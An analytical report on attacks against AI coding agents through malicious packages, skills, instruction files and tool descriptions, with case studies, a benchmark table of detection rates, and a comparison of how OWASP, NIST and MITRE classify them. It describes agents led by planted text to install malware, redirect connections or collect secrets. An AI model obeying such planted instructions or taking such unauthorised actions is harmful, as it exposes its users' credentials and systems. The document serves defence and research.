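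The attackers used two layers of packages. The outer packages did something useful and contained no malicious code, and the attackers boasted in the readme files about how well they worked. These packages depended on many popular packages and a few malicious ones, which stole passwords and keys. Later versions of the malicious packages also added the attackers' SSH key to the victim's machine and copied whole projects. When npm removed one malicious package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and pointed an outer package to it. This let the outer packages keep building a reputation while the attackers replaced the malicious ones.

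Pezo suspects that the readme files were meant for AI agents. An attacker can try out a description on a model before publishing it, which is hard to do with human developers. The evidence that agents took the bait consists of two cases:

- In January 2026, an agent called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a site where AI agents discuss their work, that one of the outer packages had a function it needed.
- On 28 February, a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) added the same package to an automated crypto-trading agent. The commit lists Claude Opus as co-author.

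The co-author line shows that Claude was involved in the commit, but not how the package was chosen. Claude may have found the package through a search, or the developer may have asked for it by name. Pezo says the change gave the attackers access to users' wallets but doesn't report any stolen money. The trading agent appears to have been an entry in a programming contest, so it may have had few users.

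Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The attribution is plausible, but it is based on similarities. The attackers hosted their servers on Vercel, targeted cryptocurrency developers and kept working on one package for six months, which fits the group's habits but also those of many other criminals. The stronger evidence is that the malware sent stolen data to addresses that followed the group's usual pattern, and that the campaign overlapped with earlier ones researchers had tied to North Korea. However, the malware didn't descend from any of the group's three well-known malware families.

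PromptMink is best described as persuasion. The readme files made false or misleading claims about a product, which a person choosing a package could also have believed. As far as Pezo reports, the files didn't order the model to do anything, so a detector that looks for hidden commands would probably miss them.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported that it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the agent was working in the Downloads folder and following AGENTS.md, a project instruction file there.

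The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, it told Codex to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to an MCP server the attacker had chosen and install the package.

There is no confirmed victim. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any code ran. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) says the file tricked Codex into installing malware, but that happened only when the researchers repeated the attack on an isolated test machine. npm has since removed the package (KIberblick, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, 2026).

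Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. Forever Security's researchers showed that a website can save a file there without a click and choose the file's name, but they didn't show that this happened to the customer.

In the researchers' tests, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, and in about half the tests that file redirected Claude Code's connection to their server. A real attacker could have used this redirect to steal the user's login token.

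This was prompt injection, because the agent followed instructions in a stranger's file. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow instruction files. That seems too generous to the companies, because a harness could request the user's approval before loading instructions from the Downloads folder without changing how it treats real projects.

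### Setup instructions that name the wrong package

A document can also mislead an agent without addressing it. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) changed project files, such as the readme or the list of required packages, and then asked agents to set up the Python projects and install their dependencies. One scenario used a misspelled package name, and others directed pip to an additional, untrusted server. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing anything.

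They tested nine combinations of harness and model. The table shows five of them, with 10 or 30 runs behind each figure.

| What was wrong | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Cursor, automatic choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obvious misspelling** | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| **Missing or changed hyphen** | 100% | 63% | 83% | 97% | 7% |
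| **Untrusted server on the internet** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Untrusted server named only in the package list** | 100% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| **Version with a known security flaw** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Package suggested by an error message** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most agents were good at spotting suspicious package names but often missed suspicious sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models have read many warnings about misspelled packages, whereas companies routinely use additional servers for legitimate reasons.

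The harness also changed the result. Sonnet 4.6 always rejected the untrusted internet server in Copilot CLI and never did in Claude Code. Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted server on the user's own machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, compared with 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause for approval before a command runs. But they changed the whole harness, including its prompts, so the experiment doesn't establish that the pause made the difference.

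These cases are closer to plain error than the Forever Security case is. The user asked the agent to follow the project's setup instructions, which were wrong. But the agents didn't trust all text equally, since they all refused a package suggested by an error message.

### Are agents worse than people at this?

Pezo says that PromptMink was better at fooling agents than people, but gives no count for either. Bagmar and Saraf argue that using an agent removes the moment when a developer might notice something odd before pressing Enter. They acknowledge that they didn't test any developers.

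Agents may well be better than people at catching misspelled package names. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment, run before coding agents existed, that recorded 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks. In their own tests, agents caught nearly every obvious misspelling.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between agents and people, based on proposed changes to popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known security flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. Agents also introduced 98 more flaws than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

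This is weak evidence about malicious packages. The flaw in a flawed version is usually an honest mistake by its author, and the agents and people may have been doing different work. A few large changes may also account for most of the count. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) used data from the same collection and found that only 1.3% of agents' proposed changes added a new dependency. The claim that agents are worse than people at avoiding malicious packages is therefore unproven, and it is probably false for simple misspellings.

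### Checking a package before the agent installs it

Checking whether a package exists doesn't catch a malicious one once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the names its detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. The detector therefore also checks the package's name and registry record.

In the test of eight models, giving the models real package information as they wrote reduced the share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%, which is still too high. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors the model's output as it is written and aims to prevent invented names altogether. Neither method would block a real package that is malicious.

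Warnings in the prompt help agents catch only the problem they mention. When Bagmar and Saraf told Codex to check where packages came from, its detection rate for the server named only in the package list rose from 0% to 93%, but it still installed the flawed package version every time. In a separate test, telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions raised its detection of a flawed version from 2 of 10 runs to all 10.

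They also built a program that checks each pip installation before it runs, including the package's name, age and source. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried, missing only the package suggested by an error message, which every agent had refused to install anyway. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. These results are promising, but they make the program look better than it is because the researchers designed it for those attacks. The program also doesn't cover some other ways of installing packages.

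An approved list is stricter, since the agent can install only what someone has already accepted. daily.dev reports that security agencies recommend such lists, along with human approval before an agent installs a dependency. None of the experiments above measured how well these lists work, but they should block both a newly registered slopsquatting package and function-color, since neither would be on the list.

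PromptMink shows how a carelessly made list could fail. A reviewer could have read one of the outer packages, found no malicious code and approved it. One of these packages had no malicious dependency until version 1.0.2. The list therefore has to specify exact versions and include everything those versions depend on. The drawback is that developers must wait for a review whenever they need a new package or version.

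Asking the user to confirm the command has a similar weakness, because the command looks normal if the untrusted server appears only in the project's package list. A useful confirmation prompt would show which packages will be installed, how old they are and where they come from.

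## Is an attack on an AI tool's software a kind of prompt injection?

An agent that installs a malicious package may have followed an attacker's instruction, relied on a faulty setup file or invented the package's name. The malware is the same in each case, but only the first is clearly prompt injection. Security organisations define prompt injection differently, which affects who receives the bug report and what customers buy to protect themselves.

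### Counting all hostile text

The broadest view is that hostile text is prompt injection no matter how it reached the model. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance, comes close to this view in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks last revised in August 2026. According to Respan (2026), a company that tests AI agents, OWASP's definition covers any input that makes the model act against the application developer's intentions. That input could be a user's message, a web page, a tool's output, an image or something the model stored in memory.

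OWASP calls an injection direct if the text comes from the user or from someone with the user's access path, and indirect if it comes from outside material that the user neither wrote nor saw. "Access path" is broad enough to include a browser extension that types into the chat box. *Man-in-the-Prompt* (Paganini, 2025) classes LayerX's extension attack as prompt injection for much the same reason.

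Prompt injection used to be a narrower term. SC Media reports that in 2023 OWASP closely associated it with jailbreaks, in which users write prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

The argument for one broad category is that these attacks exploit the same weakness. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of them to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. If the model can't tell the two apart, it makes little difference whether a hostile sentence came from a web page or a plugin. In their MCP survey, Wang and colleagues call tool poisoning a variant of prompt injection, although they discuss it under supply-chain security.

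Even this definition leaves out the extra line of code in postmark-mcp, because the model never received it.

### Giving the supply chain its own entry

OWASP's list also has a separate entry for Supply Chain, ranked fourth in 2026. Respan's summary of the entry is mostly about models: their training data, the adapters people use to modify them, and the platforms that host them. Plugins had their own entry in 2023, but OWASP has since split it between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool is allowed to do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from.

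OWASP published a second list, for agents, in December 2025. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the older list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that acts, with tools and memory. The agent list has its own supply-chain entry, ASI04. *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Disesdi Shoshana Cox, 2026) quotes the entry's definition, which covers third-party agents, tools and related material that "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". OWASP has a separate entry for agents because they can load new tools and prompts while they run, whereas ordinary software has mostly fixed dependencies.

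NIST also separates the two risks. It defines prompt injection by what the attacker controls. A direct attack requires the ability to query the model, and an indirect attack requires control of something the model will read, such as a document. NIST puts supply-chain attacks in their own class because AI is software and inherits software's weaknesses, including reliance on third-party plugins. Its diagram of attacks on generative AI doesn't include supply-chain attacks. Cisco explains that they aren't a violation specific to a model.

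Some attacks still fit more than one entry, though. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the agent list, illustrates ASI04 in *Agentic Security* with a tool that connects an agent to GitHub. An attacker crafts input that makes the tool return text suggesting further actions. The agent treats the text as guidance and carries out the actions with its own credentials. This is presented as a supply-chain attack, but it also fits OWASP's definition of indirect prompt injection.

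Amazon Q 1.84.0 has collected even more labels:

- Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give it as an example of Tool Misuse.
- PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* lists it as a supply-chain incident.
- Snyk also treats it as a supply-chain incident, but describes the planted instructions as "similar to prompt injection".

Each label describes part of what happened. OWASP's lists are more useful as reminders of risks than for classifying incidents.

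### Treating them as steps

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes 16 tactics in ATLAS, which are the attacker's goals at each phase. One attack can use several techniques in turn, so it can include both prompt injection and supply-chain compromise, and MITRE does not have to choose between them.

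In January 2026 a security researcher demonstrated such an attack with a poisoned skill for ClawdBot, the assistant later renamed OpenClaw. It fits ATLAS roughly as follows:

1. The researcher published the skill on ClawdHub, a public registry. This is preparation, which MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers.
2. Users added the skill to their assistants. The attack had now entered through the supply chain, as in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool*.
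3. An assistant used the skill, which corresponds to MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*.
4. Text in the skill got the assistant to run a command that contacted the researcher's server. This was the prompt injection, which belongs to the execution phase.

The researcher used the access only to warn people. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists the case under both publishing and supply-chain compromise. ATLAS can also describe the Cline case, in which the injection came before the malicious release.

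MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* technique covers both altered tool descriptions and hidden program logic, so the label doesn't distinguish attacks through text from attacks through code. PromptRiskDB lists postmark-mcp under this technique, although that attack worked entirely through code. A defender can tell from the entry that the attacker corrupted a tool, but not whether a more careful model could have prevented the harm.

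Chu makes a related criticism of security surveys that sort attacks by type. A designer who knows only that an attack is "prompt injection" or "poisoning" can't tell which component to protect.

### Two tests

Another way to sort these attacks is to imagine that one problem has gone away and see which attacks would still work.

In the obedience test, we assume that the model never obeys an instruction from an untrusted source. The model can't see who typed a sentence, so it has to judge the source by how the text arrived. We assume it does this perfectly, following messages that arrive from the developer, the operator or the user and treating everything else as information.

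Applying the authenticity test means assuming that every package is authentic and unaltered, so it contains only what its own developers put there. Those developers may still be dishonest.

| Attack | If the model never obeyed untrusted text | If every package were authentic |
|---|---|---|
| **postmark-mcp** | Works. The tool's code copies the email. | Works. The package's own developer added the line. |
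| **Altered extension in Cursor's marketplace** | Works. The code runs without the model. | Fails. The attacker had altered Anthropic's extension. |
| **Hooks in a project folder** | Works. The harness runs them. | Works if the project's author is the attacker. |
| **Prompt written by a browser extension** | Works. It arrives as the user's message. | Works if the extension's developer is the attacker. |
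| **Poisoned tool description** | Mostly fails. | Works. The tool's author wrote it. |
| **Amazon Q 1.84.0, without its syntax error** | Works unless the model refuses to delete files. The prompt arrives as the user's request. | Fails. An outsider had changed Amazon's code. |
| **Cline** | Fails at the first step, if the harness marks the issue title as a stranger's text. | The injection works, but the planted cache files and the malicious release don't. |

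Five of the seven attacks would work on a model that never obeyed untrusted text. The model's judgement makes no difference to postmark-mcp, the Cursor extension or ordinary hooks, and calling them prompt injection would only cause confusion. The poisoned description and the first step of the Cline attack depend on a model obeying untrusted text, so they are prompt injection in the narrow sense used at the start. The browser extension and Amazon Q are harder to classify.

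### A prompt in the user's name

NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A vulnerable site pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and part of the text runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the text to the database separately. OWASP notes that language models have no direct equivalent.

If someone invented an equivalent of parameterised queries for language models, it would stop an instruction hidden in a readme file, because the file would arrive as data, but not a prompt that malware typed into the chat box, because that prompt would arrive through the channel for commands. Parameterised queries likewise don't stop an intruder who has logged in to the database and is typing commands.

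OWASP's definition supports two answers for a forged prompt. The prompt counts as direct injection because the attacker submits it the same way the user would. But if it asks an email assistant to summarise the latest emails, the assistant does exactly what its developer intended, which is a reason not to call it injection. The problem is that the user never made the request, and in that respect the attack is more like using a stolen password than hiding an instruction in a web page.

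Protection therefore requires evidence that the user wrote the prompt. Paganini mentions prompt signing, in which software adds a digital signature to each prompt before sending it. The signature would reveal later changes, but an extension that can edit the chat box could change the text before the software signs it. Paganini also mentions labelling each piece of text with its source, which wouldn't help because the forged prompt would carry the user's label.

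A model can still refuse a forged prompt because of its content. It might refuse to wipe a disk no matter who asked, and Claude did refuse some of the Nx malware's prompts. But refusing every request that might be forged would make an assistant useless, since even an ordinary request, such as one for a summary of recent emails, could be forged.

### How far does trust in a tool extend?

Poisoned tool descriptions fail the obedience test only if "untrusted" has a sensible limit. The user chose to install the unit converter discussed earlier, which gives its author some authority to explain how to convert units but none to decide where email goes. A model that respected this limit would ignore the converter's false note about the email tool.

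The right response is less clear when the data requested in a tool's description is an input to that tool, like the user's SSH key in Invariant Labs' adding tool. A tool's developer normally decides which inputs it takes, so identifying who wrote the description doesn't give the model enough reason to refuse. The model also has to judge that adding two numbers doesn't require a private key.

Skills and project instruction files are even harder cases because their purpose is to instruct the model. If installing a skill makes its author a trusted source, a hostile skill's instructions also count as trusted, and the attack works. If it doesn't, the model can't follow honest skills either.

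The Cline result also depends on the software around the model. Cline's automatic job pasted the issue title into Claude's prompt, so a model that classified text by the channel it came through could have treated the stranger's words as Cline's own. To prevent this, the job would have had to pass the title separately and mark it as outside material.

False information from an untrusted source can mislead a model even if the model ignores all instructions from that source. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes attackers who place false information, hidden instructions or both where an agent's tools will retrieve them. The relabelled button in the ClaudeBleed tests and PromptMink's readme files also relied on deception rather than instructions. Some people would call these attacks prompt injection because hostile text changed what the model did, but perfectly separating instructions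 from data wouldn't stop them.

### Injections that need no corrupted software

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, would still work if every software package were authentic, because the attacker doesn't have to alter any of Microsoft's software. In a variant Sotiropoulos describes, the attacker sends the victim an email containing a hidden instruction. When the victim later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company.

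The same is true of instructions in web pages, shared documents and GitHub issues. According to Respan, instructions can also be hidden in images or audio, or persist in an assistant's memory and affect later sessions. Checking a package's signature doesn't stop any of these. It also wouldn't stop the attack in Sotiropoulos's GitHub example, because the attacker only has to influence what a genuine tool returns.

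Poisoned tool descriptions would also remain, because a description can be authentic and still deceptive. A stricter test could also rule out false names. That would have made postmark-mcp much less credible, but the same line of code would work in an email tool with an accurate name.

Of the attacks in the table, postmark-mcp, project hooks and the prompt written by a browser extension can pass both tests. In each case the user accepted software written by the attacker. The software was what its author intended, and the model, if it was involved, did what appeared to be the user's request. A better model or a better signature would not be enough to prevent these attacks. The user would have to choose different software, or there would have to be limits on what the software could do.

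### Confused and dishonest deputies

Security researchers have an older name for part of the problem, "confused deputy", which means a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that was allowed to write to a system's billing file. Users weren't allowed to, but they could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

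Prompt injection fits this description well. The attacker who wrote the title of the Cline issue couldn't run commands on Cline's build machine, but Claude could. In Sotiropoulos's example, a developer's assistant accidentally passes a powerful GitHub token to a less privileged agent, and an attacker can then ask that agent to make a private repository public.

Chu calls the reversal of authority described earlier "principal trust inversion" and attributes every attack in the survey on agents' use of tools to it. That claim doesn't cover the whole software ecosystem, which Chu treats as a separate layer.

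Some attacks on the software also fit the confused deputy pattern. A harness that runs a stranger's hook gives that stranger the user's permissions. A browser agent that accepts a forged prompt treats another program's instructions as its user's. The postmark-mcp package fits less well because its own code misused its users' permission. They let it send their email, and it used that access to send copies to its developer.

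In both prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, someone trusts a program or model with the power to act for them, and an attacker gains control of how it uses that power. The two can therefore do similar damage, but that doesn't make one a kind of the other. They overlap when hostile text reaches a model through software that the user trusted.

### What the label changes

People often infer from the label who should fix the problem. If they call a browser-extension attack prompt injection, they may report it to the AI provider, which can't control what extensions do on a web page. They may report a poisoned tool description to the registry if they consider it a supply-chain problem. The registry can remove that tool but can't stop models from following the next poisoned description. In the Cline case, Anthropic could have tried to make Claude more resistant, but Cline could have removed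 Claude's shell access the same day.

How an attack is classified also affects how people rate the flaw. EchoLeak received an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws and, according to Hive Security, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Man-in-the-Prompt received no entry, and Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about whether project settings that start programs are a flaw. These decisions seem to depend more on whether a vendor accepts that its product failed to work as promised than on the possible harm.

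OWASP's ranking may have a similar problem. For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and had enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. Those incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first overall but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

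That is plausible, but classification could also contribute. An analyst limited to one category for the Cline case could reasonably pick Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency or Supply Chain. If many incidents fit several categories, the count for each depends partly on the analyst's rule for choosing between them.

The entry number LLM03 referred to Supply Chain in the 2025 edition but refers to Excessive Agency in the 2026 edition, so readers may look up the wrong risk if a security report gives the number without the year.

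Whether a company thinks it has a prompt-injection problem or a supply-chain problem may affect which defense it buys. A detector that scans text for prompt injection would have missed postmark-mcp, and software that checks signatures would have missed EchoLeak. Security testing can leave similar gaps. Respan points out that a tester can check for some risks just by talking to an agent, but needs access to the build process to check the supply chain. It recommends reporting untested risks as untested instead of counting them as passed, which goes somewhat against its own interest because it sells this kind of testing.

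OWASP's general advice, which Invicti quotes, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. In an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

This is good advice for the Cline case, but it depends on the surrounding system being sound. In many of the attacks here, the attacker's code was part of that system. HookPry's malicious hooks, for example, could usually weaken the harness's restrictions. Controls on an agent therefore need to be somewhere its plugins can't change them.

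## How common are these attacks, and how much harm is confirmed?

Reports on these attacks often mix up four measures: how many malicious components researchers found, how often those components were downloaded, how many machines ran the code, and what losses have been demonstrated. Only the last measures confirmed harm. The Cline attack involved one malicious release, which was downloaded about 4,000 times. Nobody has published how many machines ran it, and the only demonstrated harm is an unwanted installation of OpenClaw.

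Downloads usually outnumber victims. A build server that reinstalls a package ten times a day produces 70 downloads a week from one machine. Particle.news' *Sonatype Report Flags Industrialized Open‑Source Malware as Downloads Reach 9.8 Trillion* reports that 86% of the traffic to Maven Central, the main Java registry, came from cloud providers, and attributes this to automated, repeated builds. Attackers can also inflate download counts.

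Published figures also miss some victims because they cover only the malware somebody found, and a company whose keys are stolen may never learn which package took them. One download can reach many machines if a company keeps a copy on an internal server. There is no standard correction for overcounting or undercounting, so a download count isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on the number of victims.

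### Counting malicious skills

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two websites that index skills on GitHub. They flagged 4,287 as suspicious using pattern matching, with help from a language model that read the instructions. They then ran each flagged skill in an isolated container containing fake credentials, and 762 did something that needed explaining. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

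A single actor made 85 of the 157, each imitating a different brand. Without that actor, the share would have been 0.07%, so the result depends heavily on who happened to be active that month.

The 0.16% is also a lower bound. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, which is too short to catch malware that waits longer before acting. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were missed attacks and 93.2% contained dormant triggers. If 1.9% of all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates were missed attacks, that would add about 80 malicious skills. If every dormant trigger were harmful too, the total would be around 4% of the collection, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many were.

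Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) got a similar figure by a different method in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*. A small language model picked out the five passages in each skill that seemed most likely to steer an agent, and a larger model judged them. They confirmed 131 of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces as malicious (0.10%). They reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand and couldn't determine whether 121 of them were malicious. The method caught only 11 of 21 planted attacks in a laboratory test, so the count of 131 is probably low as well.

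### ClawHavoc

The share of malicious skills was far higher on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, in early 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (11.9%). Of these, 335 listed a fake prerequisite program that installed Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs. Koi named this set ClawHavoc. Bitdefender's early estimate was about 17%, according to Unit 42.

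Koi later raised the count to 824, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February other investigators had attributed at least 1,184 skills to the campaign. All of them came from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing a skill took only one text file and an account more than a week old, so a thousand malicious skills did not require much work or many attackers. The attackers also inflated downloads and ratings to rank above legitimate skills, so download counts can't be used to estimate the number of victims.

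By 31 May, a much smaller share of ClawHub's skills was rated malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the marketplace's own verdicts on 67,453 skills, of which 206 (0.3%) were malicious. Some of that fall must be dilution, since this collection was more than twenty times the size of Koi's. It also contained only skills that were still public, so it left out any that ClawHub had already removed.

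### Why the shares differ so much

Some published percentages are higher because they count something other than malice. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* gives a "risk rate" of 15.6% for agent skills. In its closer scan of 3,267 skills, the rules triggered most often were for running shell commands and contacting outside servers, and many legitimate skills need to do both.

| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
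|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Malicious after review by two people | 0.10% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two people | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Malicious according to ClawHub's automated review | 0.3% |
| **Koi's ClawHavoc audit** | 2,857 | Malicious according to Koi | 11.9% |
| Phoenix Security | 42,480 | Risky according to an automated scan | 15.6% |

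Automated scanners disagree too much for any one of them to establish how common malicious skills are. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners each checked the same 27,111 skills. At least two scanners flagged 2,370 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Human review also removes many flags. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven registries and could confirm 400.

A reasonable guess is that a few in every thousand skills in a large index are malicious. Users search for popular subjects and install what ranks highly rather than picking at random, and the ClawHavoc attackers exploited both habits, so none of these shares is the chance that a user will install a malicious skill.

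### Harmful code or harmful instructions?

Most confirmed malicious skills seem to rely on code. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 110 of the 157 malicious skills downloaded and ran outside programs without trying to override the agent's rules. Another 16 tried to override the rules without downloading programs, 8 did both, and 23 did neither.

This is hard to divide between the direct route and the context route. The researchers found 84.2% of the individual harmful elements in the skills' main instruction files and only 8.5% in executable code. A download command in an instruction file does nothing until an agent or a person runs it. Many of the 110 skills may therefore have needed a model to follow their instructions, even though ordinary malware carried out the theft.

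Etteib and colleagues sorted the 82 malicious skills that were disguised as harmless tools by their main goal. Stealing credentials accounted for 35, installing malware for 34 and prompt injection for only 2. But the credential-stealing group includes a "deployment" skill that described collecting a project's secret files and uploading them to shared storage without asking for approval. If the agent does this because of the skill's text, the theft happens by the context route, even though the skill isn't counted under prompt injection.

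Another problem with ClawHub's verdicts is that its automated reviewer sees the scanners' results first, so it may be more likely to call a skill malicious when an antivirus program already has. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines instructions and permissions, flagged 14. This difference may therefore exaggerate how often malicious skills rely on code rather than instructions.

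### MCP servers: many flaws, little visible malice

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of MCP tools, looked for flaws rather than attacks. It analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. The researchers tested 150 of the reports by hand and confirmed 124 (83%). In one kind of flaw, a server blocks dangerous commands but also offers a tool for writing files, so an attacker can write the forbidden command into a script and run the script.

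Zha and colleagues assumed that every server's author was honest and that the attacker was someone else who could call the tools. The 27,123 reports are therefore not a count of malicious tools, and most are unconfirmed. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), which covered 12,230 tools, also measured what attackers could exploit.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, did look for malice, or at least for one form of it. In August 2026 the official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353. Not one had a tool description with an openly hostile instruction. When a search of n servers finds no cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval used in the study is

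1.96² / (n + 1.96²),

which gives 0.027% for 14,353 servers.

That limit is too low because the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories. Using that number for n raises the limit to 0.09%. Both figures assume that the scanner would recognise a poisoned description. It relied on four text patterns, and Kraishan couldn't measure how many poisoned descriptions they would miss because there were no real cases to check. Shaikh and Montaruli's test showed that fixed patterns can miss many attacks.

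The scan would probably have missed postmark-mcp too, because none of the scan's categories covers a tool that secretly copies an email. Malicious updates are even harder to count. Among 8,900 servers with several versions, 370 had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but the registry's data isn't enough to tell a routine move from a takeover.

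### The large campaigns of 2026

The clearest confirmed loss is GitHub's. In May 2026 attackers got into an employee's machine through a malicious VS Code extension and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. According to Phoenix Security, GitHub confirmed the figure. The malware also added a start-up hook to Claude Code so that it would run again after the extension was gone.

Miasma, a worm that spreads with stolen credentials, used AI tools more heavily. Dataminr reports that from 29 May the worm compromised 32 of Red Hat's npm packages and then 57 others, in more than 286 versions. A second branch of the attack didn't use npm. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how, on 3 June, an attacker added a program to five GitHub repositories and set five developer tools, including Claude Code, to start it automatically. As with the project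 hooks described earlier, starting the program didn't depend on the model's output. The npm branch could spread without AI tools.

Dataminr attributes the disabling of 73 Microsoft repositories on GitHub to the Miasma worm. The CyberSec Guru's *Miasma Worm Weaponizes AI Coding Agents*, a weaker source, says that only 49 of the 73 were Microsoft's and that they disappeared within 105 seconds as a containment measure. If so, the figure measures the size of the response, and some of those repositories may have lost nothing. On 9 June somebody published what they claimed was the worm's full source code, with components aimed at 15 AI coding agents, so others can now reuse it.

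The attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents, was more conventional. On 17 June an attacker republished 141 of its npm packages in under an hour, each with one new dependency that imitated a popular date library (Makari, in *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*). Rankiteo's *Hackers Compromise 140+ Mastra npm Packages to Steal Credentials* says the malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, browser history and developers' credentials. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly targets the financial sector.

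Mastra's core package normally has 918,000 downloads a week, or about 5,500 an hour. These figures do not measure how many people received the malware. The attack targeted AI software but did not involve a model.

In TrapDoor, a campaign from May, attackers tried to get AI coding assistants to steal secrets. Phoenix Security describes 34 malicious packages that planted hidden instructions in the rules files of Cursor and Claude Code, telling the assistant to run a "security scan" that collected secrets. The attackers also proposed changes containing such files to three well-known AI projects. The packages ran ordinary malicious code too, so a stolen key wouldn't by itself show that an assistant had followed the instructions.

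| Campaign | Role of AI tools or software | Published figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ClawHavoc** | Target, and often the means | 1,184 skills | Malicious components |
| **GitHub theft** | A means of staying on the machine | About 3,800 repositories | Confirmed loss |
| **TrapDoor** | Target and means | 34 packages | Malicious components |
| **Miasma** | Means, in one of two branches | 89 npm packages | Malicious components |
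| **Mastra** | Target only | 141 packages | Malicious components |

### Are attacks increasing?

Phoenix Security counted 14 supply-chain campaigns in 2025 and 37 between January and 7 June 2026. These counts are the source of a claim that circulated in mid-2026, that the first half of the year had seen 2.6 times as many campaigns as all of 2025. ThreatCluster's *AI Coding Agents Exploited in Rising Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) repeats the claim and lists Sonatype, a software security company, among its sources, so readers could easily credit the figure to Sonatype by mistake.

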